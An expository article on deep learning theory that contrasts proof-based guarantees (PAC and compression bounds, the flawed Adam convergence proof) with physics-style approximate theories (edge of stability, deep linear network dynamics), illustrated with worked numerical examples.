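# Physics-like and math-like theories of deep learning: rigour against closeness to practice

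## Two styles of theory and the terms they share

Deep learning theory is the attempt to explain mathematically why neural networks learn from data, and to predict how well they will perform on new data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a researcher can write down the training rule exactly and record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. But it is hard to work out from the rule what a large network will end up doing, and researchers disagree about what sort of theory would help. Some want theorems, which guarantee a result whenever stated assumptions hold. Others accept approximations and judge a theory by how well it predicts measurements, as physicists often do. A third group would put experiment ahead of both.

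### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers. An input, such as an image or a passage of text, passes through layers of simple units called neurons, and each connection between neurons has a strength called its weight. The weights and a few similar numbers are the network's parameters, which theorists write together as θ. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

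Training requires a measure of how badly the network is doing, called the loss. When the target is a quantity, the loss on one example is often the squared difference between output and target. When the network chooses among classes, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right class. A network that gives the right class a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that example, and one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 0.01.

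Gradient descent lowers the average loss over the training examples in small steps. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter grows. Each step moves the parameters the opposite way:

θ(next) = θ − η × gradient

The number η is the learning rate, or step size. Computing the gradient over millions of examples is slow, so practitioners almost always estimate it from a small random batch, a method called stochastic gradient descent. Theorists often study the full-batch version because it has no randomness.

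A network could reach low loss on its training examples by memorising them, so it is also judged by its test error, the error on new data from the same source. The generalisation gap is the difference between test and training error. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) split a language model's test loss into three parts: the randomness of text that no model could predict, the shortfall in fitting the training data, and the generalisation gap. A theorem about gradient descent usually concerns the shortfall, while a theorem about generalisation usually concerns the gap.

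Classical theory expected the gap to be large for an overparameterised network, meaning one with more parameters than training examples, because such a network can fit almost anything. Whether language models are overparameterised depends on what counts as an example. Finzi and colleagues put the best ratio for a fixed computing budget at about one parameter for every 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a model trained at that ratio is not overparameterised if each token counts as an example. But the tokens within a document are far from independent, and modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.

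The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train these models in stages. Pretraining uses a very large and varied body of data and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then trains the network further for a narrower purpose, for instance on radiological images or with rewards for outputs that people prefer. A theory that assumes random initial weights therefore applies at best to pretraining, because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights.

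### Ren's two definitions

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, compares the two styles. Math-like theory aims to prove guarantees, under well-defined assumptions, about how well a network generalises, whether training succeeds, or which functions a network can represent. Ren's examples are convergence proofs for gradient descent and bounds based on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Physics-like theory builds approximate models that explain and predict the observed behaviour of networks, without seeking absolute guarantees.

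Ren's examples of the physics-like style are more varied:

- the information bottleneck, the idea that a network compresses its input while keeping what it needs to predict the label;
- local elasticity, the tendency of a training step on one example to change the output mostly on similar examples;
- the study of loss landscapes, that is, of the shape of the loss as the parameters vary;
- the circuit hypothesis, on which small groups of components inside a Transformer (the design behind most language models) carry out identifiable computations.

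Ren credits math-like theory with clarity and reliability and physics-like theory with staying near the empirical frontier, and concludes that "both are essential". But Ren also argues that algorithms now change too quickly for strict guarantees to keep up, so the thesis leans towards physics-like theory.

The examples are harder to classify than the definitions suggest. Ren lists loss landscapes as physics-like, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reports a rigorous theorem about them. For sufficiently overparameterised networks of a common type, all the best solutions belong to one connected region instead of lying in separate valleys. So a result's topic does not determine its style, and it helps to ask more exactly what the result guarantees and how researchers arrived at it.

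### Worst case and average case

The two styles differ partly in which situations their results cover. The standard framework for guarantees about test error is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) describes it as the search for the best learning rate in the worst case over all data distributions consistent with a given class of target functions. ("Learning rate" here means how fast error falls as examples accumulate, not the step size η.) *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) points out that such bounds depend on the complexity of the function class and the number of examples, but not on the learning algorithm or the rule to be learned.

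The simplest bound of this family shows the strength and the weakness. Suppose a learner picks one function from a list of H candidates after seeing m independent examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new data exceeds its training error by at most

√[(ln H + ln 1/δ) / 2m]

With a million candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this comes to 3 percentage points, whatever the data look like. If the candidates are instead all the settings of a million parameters that can each take two values, the same formula gives 589 percentage points. That bound is correct, but researchers call it vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent anyway.

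Statistical physicists study the typical case rather than the worst case. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) describes their usual set-up, the teacher-student scenario, in which one network, the teacher, labels the inputs and a second, the student, learns from those labels. Because physicists specify how the data are generated, they can calculate the error a student will typically reach, whereas a worst-case bound gives only an upper limit. The result applies to real data only to the extent that the teacher is a good model of them. A worst-case bound does not need such a model, but real data are rarely the worst possible, and *A Theory of Universal Learning* cites experiments in which error fell much faster than PAC theory predicts.

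The distinction between worst-case and average-case analysis is separate from the distinction between proof and approximation. For example, *A Theory of Universal Learning* proves its results but loosens the worst-case requirement by letting the bound depend on the data distribution. It then studies what rate can be achieved for every distribution.

### How a conclusion is reached and where its assumptions come from

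The two labels also combine two choices that a theorist makes separately. The first is whether to derive conclusions by proof or by approximation. The second is whether to choose assumptions because they make the mathematics tractable or because measurements on real networks support them. Simon and colleagues draw a related distinction between "bottom-up" theory, which starts from first-principles mathematics, and "top-down" theory, which starts from an observed regularity and works towards an explanation.

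Four kinds of statement recur in the literature, and they occupy different places on this grid.

| Kind of statement | Route to the conclusion | Usual source of the assumptions | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-size theorem | Proof | Tractability or observation | A result for networks and datasets of a definite size |
| Limit theorem | Proof | Tractability | Exact behaviour as some quantity, often width, grows without bound |
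| Heuristic derivation | Calculation with unproved steps | Observation, sometimes tractability | A prediction that stands or falls by measurement |
| Fitted law | Curve fitting | Observation | A formula that summarises past measurements and extends them |

A proof can start from realistic assumptions. *Why gradient clipping accelerates training* (2019) studies clipping, which shrinks any gradient that grows too large. Standard proofs assume a fixed limit on how abruptly the gradient can change. In measurements on real networks, the abruptness of this change varied a good deal during training and tended to be greater where the gradient was larger. The paper replaces the fixed limit with a weaker assumption based on this observation, and proves that under it clipping can converge arbitrarily faster than gradient descent with a fixed step.

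The main theorem of Finzi and colleagues is also realistic in letting each token depend on the ones before it, as words in a text do, whereas the simple bound above needs independent examples. For typical values, they find that the loss exceeds a training loss of about 2 by at most about 1.8, while random guessing would score about 11 (all in nats per token, using natural logarithms). The guarantee is therefore loose but not vacuous. It applies only to a compressed version of the model, and only to a test in which each token is redrawn at random while the preceding text stays as it was in the training data.

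Approximate calculations can also start from doubtful assumptions. Early work compared the loss landscapes of deep networks with the energy of spin glasses, which are disordered magnetic materials, and concluded that poor local minima become exponentially rare in high dimensions. Huang and Deng note that the comparison assumes independence among variables and a certain redundancy among parameters, and that nobody has verified either assumption for practical networks. Despite its physical language, the calculation is no closer to practice than a theorem with the same assumptions would be.

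Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) provide a better case for the heuristic route in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They replaced the jagged path of full-batch gradient descent with a smooth average path and derived an equation for it by what they call "informal mathematical reasoning". The equation matched long training runs on several practical designs with high numerical accuracy. Some steps in the derivation are unproved, so the evidence for the equation is this match, which covers only the settings they tried.

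Limit theorems are hard to assign to either style. The best known is about infinite width. It shows that, under one way of scaling the initial weights, the internal features of an infinitely wide network do not change during training, and its behaviour can be solved exactly. The proof is rigorous, but nobody can build the network it describes. Applying the theorem to a real network therefore adds an approximation. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this with their "Discretization Hypothesis", their name for the widely shared but unproved belief that practical networks are noisy, finite versions of infinite ones. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adds that a theorem of this kind may explain why wide networks train successfully without explaining how they learn features.

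Fitted laws have no derivation at all. The best-known scaling law gives the loss of a language model with N parameters, after training on D tokens, as

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Researchers estimate all five constants from training runs. The formula is useful for planning, but it doesn't explain why the exponents have the values they do. Simon and colleagues report that no existing theory can reliably predict these exponents for realistic settings.

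### A worked example: when does gradient descent converge?

The smallest problem on which the two styles part has a single parameter θ and the loss ½λθ². The graph is a parabola with its minimum at zero, and λ is its curvature, or how steeply the sides bend upwards. The slope at θ is λθ, so one step of gradient descent gives

θ(next) = θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

Every step multiplies θ by the same factor, 1 − ηλ. After t steps the parameter is (1 − ηλ)^t times its starting value, which shrinks to zero only if the factor lies between −1 and 1. For a positive learning rate, that means η must be below 2/λ. With λ = 10 the threshold is 0.2. Starting from θ = 1:

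| Learning rate η | Factor 1 − 10η | θ after 1, 2 and 3 steps | θ after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | −0.9, 0.81, −0.729 | 0.35 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | −1.1, 1.21, −1.331 | 2.59 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lands exactly on the minimum. At 0.19, every step overshoots the minimum, but by a little less each time, so the process converges. At 0.21, each overshoot is larger than the last, and the loss grows without limit.

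With more parameters, the same arithmetic applies separately along each principal direction of the bowl. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl whose curvatures are 20 and 1. Gradient descent converges in both directions with a step size of 0.09, but with 0.11 it converges only along the shallow direction and diverges along the steep one, so the run as a whole diverges. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, therefore limits the step size.

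For a parabola with curvature λ > 0 and any starting point other than the minimum, gradient descent with step size η > 0 converges to the minimum if and only if η < 2/λ. This is a theorem, so it needs no experiment to confirm it. But it applies to parabolas, whose curvature is the same everywhere, and the loss of a neural network is not a parabola.

A physicist would use the result anyway. Close to the current weights, a smooth loss looks roughly like a quadratic bowl, so one can measure the sharpness there and compare it with 2/η. If η = 0.1, the limit is 20. Suppose the sharpness rises during training. At a sharpness of 5, the factor along the steepest direction is 0.5, which predicts smooth progress. At 15 it is −0.5, so the weights should swing from side to side by shrinking amounts. At 22 it is −1.2, so the swings should grow. The theorem doesn't guarantee any of these predictions for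 a network, because it holds only if the sharpness λ is constant.

The physicist then trains a network, records the sharpness and the swings, and sees where the predictions fail. In the 2021 experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the swings did begin to grow once the sharpness passed 2/η, but training did not diverge. The parabola cannot explain why training did not diverge, because growing swings carry the weights out of the region where the loss resembles a parabola.

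## The case for provable guarantees

The theorem about the parabola does not carry over to neural networks because its proof needs constant curvature, and a network's curvature changes. A reader can see this without running an experiment. Defenders of math-like theory see its main strength in the fact that a theorem states its conditions, so anyone can check whether a given network meets them. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, describes deep learning as "a mathematical enterprise" and stresses clear assumptions and careful definitions. Zhao labels statements as theorems, proof sketches or merely empirical laws so that readers do not confuse them.

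A theorem about all algorithms also covers those that nobody has tested or even invented yet, whereas an experiment shows only what happened with particular networks and datasets. Zhao gives a standard example. A class of yes-or-no functions is learnable if some algorithm can reach any desired accuracy from a fixed number of examples, whatever the distribution of the data. This is possible if and only if the class has finite VC dimension. If the VC dimension is infinite, there are arbitrarily large sets of points that the class can label in every possible way. After an algorithm has seen the labels of some points in such a set, every labelling of the others is still possible, so any algorithm can only guess, which no number of failed experiments could establish.

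Theorems can expose assumptions that people did not know they were making, such as the assumption that a function with few adjustable parameters must be simple. Zhao's counterexample is the sign of sin(ax), which has one parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can match any pattern of labels on suitably chosen points. The number of parameters is therefore an unreliable measure of how much a class of functions can fit.

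Finally, theorists can build on earlier proofs. McAllester introduced PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s, and researchers were still extending them to new kinds of language-model training in 2026.

### How a generalisation bound works

Some guarantees cover training, for example of very wide networks, but the longest-running line of research is on the generalisation gap. The bound given earlier for a finite list of candidates takes two steps to prove.

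Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how misleading a sample can be. If we choose a single function before seeing the data and test it on n independent examples, the chance that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on those examples by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²).

Training breaks the condition in that first step, because it picks the function after seeing the data and may pick one that was merely lucky. The second step allows for this by adding up the chance of bad luck over every function that training could have picked. If H is the set of candidates and |H| is their number, the total is at most |H| × e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

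gap ≤ √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here ln is the natural logarithm and δ is the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the bound fails. The training and new examples must come from the same source. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the result depends entirely on how many candidates there are:

| Candidates | Logarithm of their number | Upper limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One function, chosen in advance | 0 | 0.005 |
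| Every function with a 1,000-bit description | 693 | 0.083 |
| Every setting of one million 32-bit parameters | 22.2 million | 14.9 |

A limit of 0.083 on the gap between training error and error on new data is informative, because a function with a 5 per cent training error would have an error of at most 13.3 per cent on new data. This limit covers about 10^301 functions. For any one function, the chance that the gap exceeds the limit is only about 5 in 10^303, so the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most about 5 per cent. A limit of 14.9, or 1,490 percentage points, is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

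Bounds based on VC dimension have the same problem. Zhao proves that for networks whose neurons are on-off switches, the VC dimension grows at most slightly faster than the number of parameters. The resulting bound is informative only when there are at least about as many examples as parameters.

### Random labels and the limits of uniform convergence

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) raised the best-known objection in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a random one. Standard networks still learned the training labels almost perfectly. One network, with about 1.6 million parameters, scored about 10 per cent on new images, no better than chance. With the true labels, it scored about 86 per cent, even without the usual measures against overfitting.

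The architecture and the training method were the same in both cases, so a bound that depends only on these cannot explain the difference. To be correct for random labels, the bound has to allow a gap of 90 percentage points, and it must then allow the same gap for true labels. This rules out useful bounds from the VC dimension and from Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels.

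The bound above relies on uniform convergence, which means that training error is close to true error for all the functions in a set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* that such bounds can fail even when the set includes only the functions that training produces on real data.

In their simplest example, a few coordinates of each input determine the label and a very large number contain random noise. Gradient descent learns a linear classifier that is right on almost all new inputs, but its weights keep a trace of the noise in every training example. If the sign of that noise is reversed in each training example and nothing else changes, the classifier gets every example wrong, even though the new dataset was just as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform bound has to cover datasets like this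 one, so it must allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between training error and true error for a classifier whose true error is close to zero.

Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same thing in a network with 100,000 hidden neurons trained to tell apart two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, and the network misclassified these new points even though its test error was small. Both tasks are artificial, so they show that uniform convergence can fail but don't show that it fails for every practical network.

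### Wilson's argument

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that the random-label experiment only defeats bounds that charge for the size of the whole set of candidates. Other bounds, also decades old, charge for the particular function that training found. Before seeing the data, the researcher gives each candidate h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. In the proof, each candidate then gets a share P(h) × δ of the permitted failure probability instead of an equal share, and the bound becomes

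gap ≤ √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that this bound reduces to the earlier one if all the weights are equal. But the weights can favour simple functions, for instance by roughly halving with every extra bit in a function's shortest description. Nobody can compute the length of that description in general, but the size of any compressed file gives an upper limit on it. Wilson's recipe is to train a network by any method, measure its training error, compress the network, and put the file size into the formula. If a network compresses to 1,000 bits, the limit on the gap for 50,000 examples is 0.084, however many parameters the network has. A poor choice of weights makes the bound looser, but it remains correct.

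This bound distinguishes between true and random labels. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and a function that reproduces them all cannot, on average, have a shorter description. The formula then limits the error rate only to 1.07 or more. A limit above 1 is vacuous, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing general. For true labels, Wilson cites a bound that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6 per cent, with at least 95 per cent probability.

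Wilson also argues that the supposedly puzzling behaviour is not unique to neural networks, and concludes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". A polynomial of order 150, with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method with no layers or learned features, reproduces the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found when they randomised only some of the labels.

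The argument refutes the claim that no existing theory is consistent with what networks do, but it explains less than its conclusion suggests. The bound shows that a network generalises if it fits the data and compresses well, but not why training finds compressible networks. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions, and accepts that how networks learn their own features is still poorly understood. Simon and colleagues, who favour a physics-like theory, see such questions as the main ones left to answer.

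### What current bounds control, and how tightly

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed the first informative bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They used the PAC-Bayes method, which replaces a single trained network with a random one whose weights vary around the trained values. If many nearby settings work about equally well, the weights need not be specified precisely, and the bound is tighter. They tested a network of about 470,000 parameters on a two-class version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with about 55,000 training images. The bound on the error was about 16 per cent, and the measured error was about 3 per cent. With random labels, the bound exceeded 100 per cent. The guarantee covers the average error of the randomised network, not the error of the original.

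Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, extended compression bounds to language models with more than 800 million parameters. They restricted training so that the trained model could be stored in very few bits, and found that larger models compressed better and had tighter bounds. But *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), a follow-up, reports that the compression damaged the models so much that those with informative bounds produced ungrammatical text. The follow-up counts tokens instead of documents as examples, which makes n far larger, and extends the bounds to models with 70 billion parameters. As a result, its bounds, like the theorem of Finzi and colleagues, only cover the loss on redrawn tokens in contexts from the training data, not on new documents.

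A non-vacuous bound can also guarantee very little. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on the number of internal features a model uses instead of its number of parameters. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the bound on the loss is 14.84 bits per token, while random guessing gives 15.62 and the measured loss is 7.37. A loss of 14.84 bits is equivalent to guessing evenly among about 29,000 of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the measured loss to guessing among about 165.

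The same mathematics applies when developers keep the model fixed and search for a better prompt, with all possible prompts as the candidates. There are about e^541 prompts of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the equal-weight bound for 100 examples is 1.65, which is vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) obtains informative bounds for small datasets by choosing better weights P(h).

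Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, get much closer to measured performance by studying only fine-tuning in which a model answers problems and a program checks the answers and assigns rewards. Because they take the base model as given, they need to describe only the change to its weights. They first fine-tune a "teacher" model in the ordinary way, then train a "student" with very few adjustable numbers to imitate it, and finally round those numbers to five levels. The bound does not depend on how the student was found, so using a teacher does not loosen it.

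They applied this to a model with 4 billion parameters in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with 439,000 to 2.5 million examples in each. The bound guarantees a minimum expected accuracy on new problems of the same kind. This minimum was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's accuracy and within 6 to 11 points of the student's measured accuracy. The student kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's performance.

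This is a strong result, but it doesn't hold if the problems in deployment differ from those in training, and nobody has shown that such extreme compression works for much larger models. The proof also requires that the base model did not depend on the fine-tuning examples. That is hard to check for public mathematics problems, which may well have been in the pretraining data.

All these guarantees apply to a randomised, compressed or otherwise restricted model, or to a restricted kind of test. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) removes the restriction on the model. Whenever the original network makes a mistake, either a simpler substitute also makes one or the two disagree, so the original's error is at most the substitute's error plus their rate of disagreement. If a bound limits the substitute's error to 10 per cent and the two disagree on 4 per cent of inputs,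 the original's error is at most 14 per cent, plus a margin for sampling. Measuring disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels. This approach also avoids the problem in Nagarajan and Kolter's noise example, because a classifier that ignores the noise coordinates would be a good substitute and would rarely disagree with the original on new inputs.

For certifying a finished model, an ordinary test set is usually a better tool than a compression bound. If 10,000 labelled examples play no part in training, the trained network counts as a function chosen in advance, and the one-function bound limits the gap to 1.2 percentage points, however large the network is. Zhu and colleagues use the same shortcut when they have labelled data from a new source, which removes the compression term from their bound. The case for compression bounds is that they let the developer train on all the data and,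 unlike a test score, connect good performance to a property of the network.

### The error in Adam's convergence proof

Adam is the optimiser, or rule for turning gradients into updates, used to train many of the best-known language models. It keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and changes each parameter by an amount proportional to m/√v. Two settings between 0 and 1, β₁ for m and β₂ for v, determine how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. Kingma and Ba, who introduced Adam in 2014, claimed to prove that it converges on convex problems, where every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, in the sense that its average regret goes to zero. Regret is the total loss during the run minus the loss of the best fixed parameter value, chosen in hindsight.

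The proof that Adam converges was wrong, and *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2018) showed that the claim was also false. For any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, there is a convex problem on which Adam does not converge to the best solution. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) extended this result to all values of β₁ and β₂ with a simpler example.

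Suppose a parameter can range from −1 to 1 and the slope of the loss cycles through 2.1, −1 and −1. The slopes add up to 0.1 per cycle, so the best fixed value is −1. If β₁ and β₂ are both 0, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so all steps in a cycle are almost the same length. The parameter moves one step left and two steps right each cycle and ends up at 1, the worst possible value. Plain gradient descent would move 2.1 units left for every 2 units right and drift towards −1.

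Reddi and colleagues proposed a corrected method, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest value of √v so far. In the example, the step to the left then has length 1 and each step to the right has length 0.48, so the parameter drifts in the correct direction. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that the AMSGrad proof treated settings that could vary over time as if they were equal, a mistake also present in the original proof for Adam. They supplied a new proof.

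Practitioners mostly kept using Adam, though they almost certainly knew of the result. An earlier version of the paper by Reddi and colleagues won one of three best-paper awards at a leading conference, according to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a long review. Heilman and Mohanty note that BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used Adam or its variant AdamW, with settings that the 2018 counterexample covers. For GPT-3, β₁ was 0.9, which is less than the square root of β₂ (√0.95 ≈ 0.975). AdamW changes how the weights shrink during training, which is separate from the convergence problem.

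Defenders of proof can count this as a success, although practice had already given signs of trouble. As the 2022 review reports, Reddi and colleagues noted that Adam and similar methods had failed to converge in many applications with large output spaces. The mathematical analysis showed that the published theorem was false and why, which those failures alone had not done. It traced the problem to Adam letting the influence of a rare but important large gradient fade too quickly, and it led to a remedy. Reddi and colleagues granted that their example was carefully constructed, but thought the same effect could at least slow training in realistic cases.

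A practitioner can draw the opposite lesson, because Adam went on to train leading language models despite the false theorem, and the correct theorems changed little. At GPT-3's settings, the formulas of Heilman and Mohanty imply that their three-step example leads Adam to the wrong solution only if the large slope exceeds 2 by less than about 0.003. The average regret is then below 0.002. Adam can do worse on examples with rarer and larger gradients, and the failures with large output spaces may be of that kind. Those failures did not stop Adam from becoming the usual choice. AMSGrad's guarantee also does not extend to neural networks, because their loss is not convex. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives a simple non-convex problem on which AMSGrad converges to a local maximum.

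Both readings fit the facts, because the theorem and the practice concern different questions. The counterexamples fix β₁ and β₂ first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails to converge with those values. Heilman and Mohanty cite later work that takes the problem as given and proves that some choice of β₁ and β₂ makes Adam converge on it. This is closer to what someone training a particular model faces. But the proof came after practitioners had settled on Adam, and it doesn't show that Adam converges with their usual settings.

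## The case for approximate theory led by observation

The counterexamples to Adam are correct, but they did not tell practitioners whether Adam would work on the models they were training. Supporters of physics-like theory think that proofs about deep learning often miss practice in this way, and that researchers should accept approximation in exchange for a closer match to real networks. Their argument has four premises:

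1. Large models violate the assumptions that make proofs possible.
2. Coarse quantities, such as the loss, nevertheless behave regularly.
3. Experiments are cheap, and researchers can measure every weight.
4. An approximate theory of the real system, checked against experiment, explains more than a theorem about a different system.

The claims about assumptions, regularity and measurement are empirical and could turn out to be false. Comparing approximate theories with theorems is partly a value judgement, because it depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer choosing a learning rate will usually prefer an accurate prediction of typical behaviour, while someone who has to rule out a rare failure may prefer a guarantee, even a loose one.

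### Failed assumptions and regular behaviour

Ren lists several assumptions of theory that often fail in practice. Many theorems concern convergence to a global optimum or assume that training runs to completion. But developers often stop training early, based on performance on held-out data, and a good local optimum, or a point near one, is usually enough. Theorists often assume well-behaved data, but real data contain outliers that can strongly influence a model, and there may be far fewer examples than a theorem requires. The architecture of a large language model is also often too complicated to describe precisely in mathematics.

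These mismatches matter more for some theorems than for others. Convergence proofs depend on how training proceeds, so they are less relevant when practitioners train differently. The compression bounds that Wilson defends hold for any training method, so they do not have this problem. Ren's list is therefore a better argument against relying on convergence theorems than against guarantees in general.

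Ren came to this view after trying the classical tools. In an early project, two networks had to invent a language to communicate, and they learned fastest when parts of a message stood for parts of its meaning. Ren first tried to explain this with the VC dimension and PAC learning, but they could not capture how learning unfolded. Ren then turned to the smaller question of how one training step on one example changes the network's output on another. This change is approximately a product of three terms, which measure how similar the two examples look to the network, how its outputs are normalised, and how far its prediction was from the target. Ren compares the change to a force and adds up such forces over many steps, most notably in fine-tuning. Ren concedes that a perfect model may be unattainable, but argues that "a good enough approximation can still yield powerful insight and guide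 practice".

Simon and colleagues are the main source on regularity and measurement. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds this research, Simon contrasts deep learning with neuroscience, where theorists can write any model they like but can measure very little of the brain.

However, Simon says in the same interview that a large model costs too much to train repeatedly with different settings, so such experiments are practical only on small networks. Their results help to explain the largest networks only if the behaviour carries over, which is a further empirical claim. Simon and colleagues also acknowledge that most coarse statistics of a network follow no simple law, or at least none that anyone has found, so theorists have to search for the few that do.

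### Typical behaviour and statistical physics

Physicists have long studied systems with too many parts to follow individually. The pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, for example, obey a simple law that doesn't require tracking every molecule. In 1982 John Hopfield applied this kind of reasoning to a network that stores memories, treating each memory as a low-energy state of a system similar to a magnet. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner studied how many patterns a simple network can typically store by analysing the set of all weights that would store them. In the 1990s Saad and Solla analysed teacher-student training by following a few summary numbers, such as how closely the student's weights line up with the teacher's, instead of every weight.

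Huang and Deng set out the correspondences that physicists now use. The loss corresponds to energy, the parameters to the spins in a magnet, and the randomness of stochastic gradient descent to temperature. The comparison with temperature is loose, because the randomness differs between directions and changes with the parameters. Training therefore may not settle into the equilibrium that ordinary thermodynamics describes.

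*Neural networks* (2023), a review, describes a "gold standard" for such work: an exact formula for the training and test error of any deep network, on any data, at every moment of training. Nobody has such a formula, but Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, derived exact formulas for how a simpler kind of network, the deep linear network, learns. It multiplies its input by one table of weights after another, without the nonlinear step that ordinary neurons perform in between. Two such layers can represent only what a single layer can, but they learn differently.

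In a later paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli gave an example with four living things: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a slightly extended version, all four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying or having petals. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this table of items and properties into independent patterns called modes, each with a strength s. The strongest mode represents what the items have in common, and the next separates animals from plants. The two weakest separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

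Let a and b be the weights that the first and second layers give to one mode. The network as a whole then gives it a strength of u = ab, and the error on that mode is proportional to (s − u)². If a and b start out small and equal, and the steps are tiny, gradient descent makes u grow according to

rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)

with time in units set by the learning rate. The factor s − u is the remaining error, so growth stops when u reaches s. The factor u is there because the gradient for each layer is proportional to the weight in the other layer. While both weights are small, learning is slow. The mode then grows at an accelerating pace before levelling off, and a larger s makes the whole process faster. From a starting value u₀, the mode reaches half its final strength after a time of ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). With u₀ = 0.001, the example gives:

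| Mode | Strength s | Time to reach half strength | Share learned by time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all four | 2.65 | 1.49 | 94% |
| Animal or plant | 1.73 | 2.15 | 37% |
| Canary or salmon, oak or rose | 1.00 | 3.45 | 5% |

A network with one layer lacks the factor u, so every mode would reach half strength at about time 0.69 and 86 per cent of full strength by time 2. Depth alone therefore makes the network learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

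The formula predicts when the network will learn each mode of a particular dataset, which is typical of a physics-like result. A bound on training time that covered every possible dataset would be useless here, because a weak enough mode takes arbitrarily long to learn.

The formula is exact only for uncorrelated inputs, tiny steps and special starting weights that keep the modes from interfering with one another. Saxe and colleagues therefore compared it with simulations that started from small random weights, on a task with 32 inputs and 1,000 properties. The formula approximated the results reasonably well for both linear networks and a network with nonlinear neurons, though they warned that the nonlinear match probably depends on the problem. In the 2018 paper, they cite an earlier simulation in which a nonlinear network first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees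 from flowers, and finally individual items. These comparisons support the predicted order of learning in some nonlinear networks, but they do not test the predicted times in a large language model.

### Roberts's argument from sparsity

Nothing so far explains why a system with billions of parameters should have a simple description. In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, the physicist Daniel Roberts (2021) offers a reason based on the no-free-lunch theorem, under which every learning algorithm does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. He illustrates it with black-and-white images of nine pixels. There are 512 such images and about 10¹⁵⁴ ways to sort them into two classes. For most of these ways, knowing the labels of some images doesn't help predict the rest. Networks can learn because the tasks people care about are a tiny and highly structured subset of all possible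 tasks.

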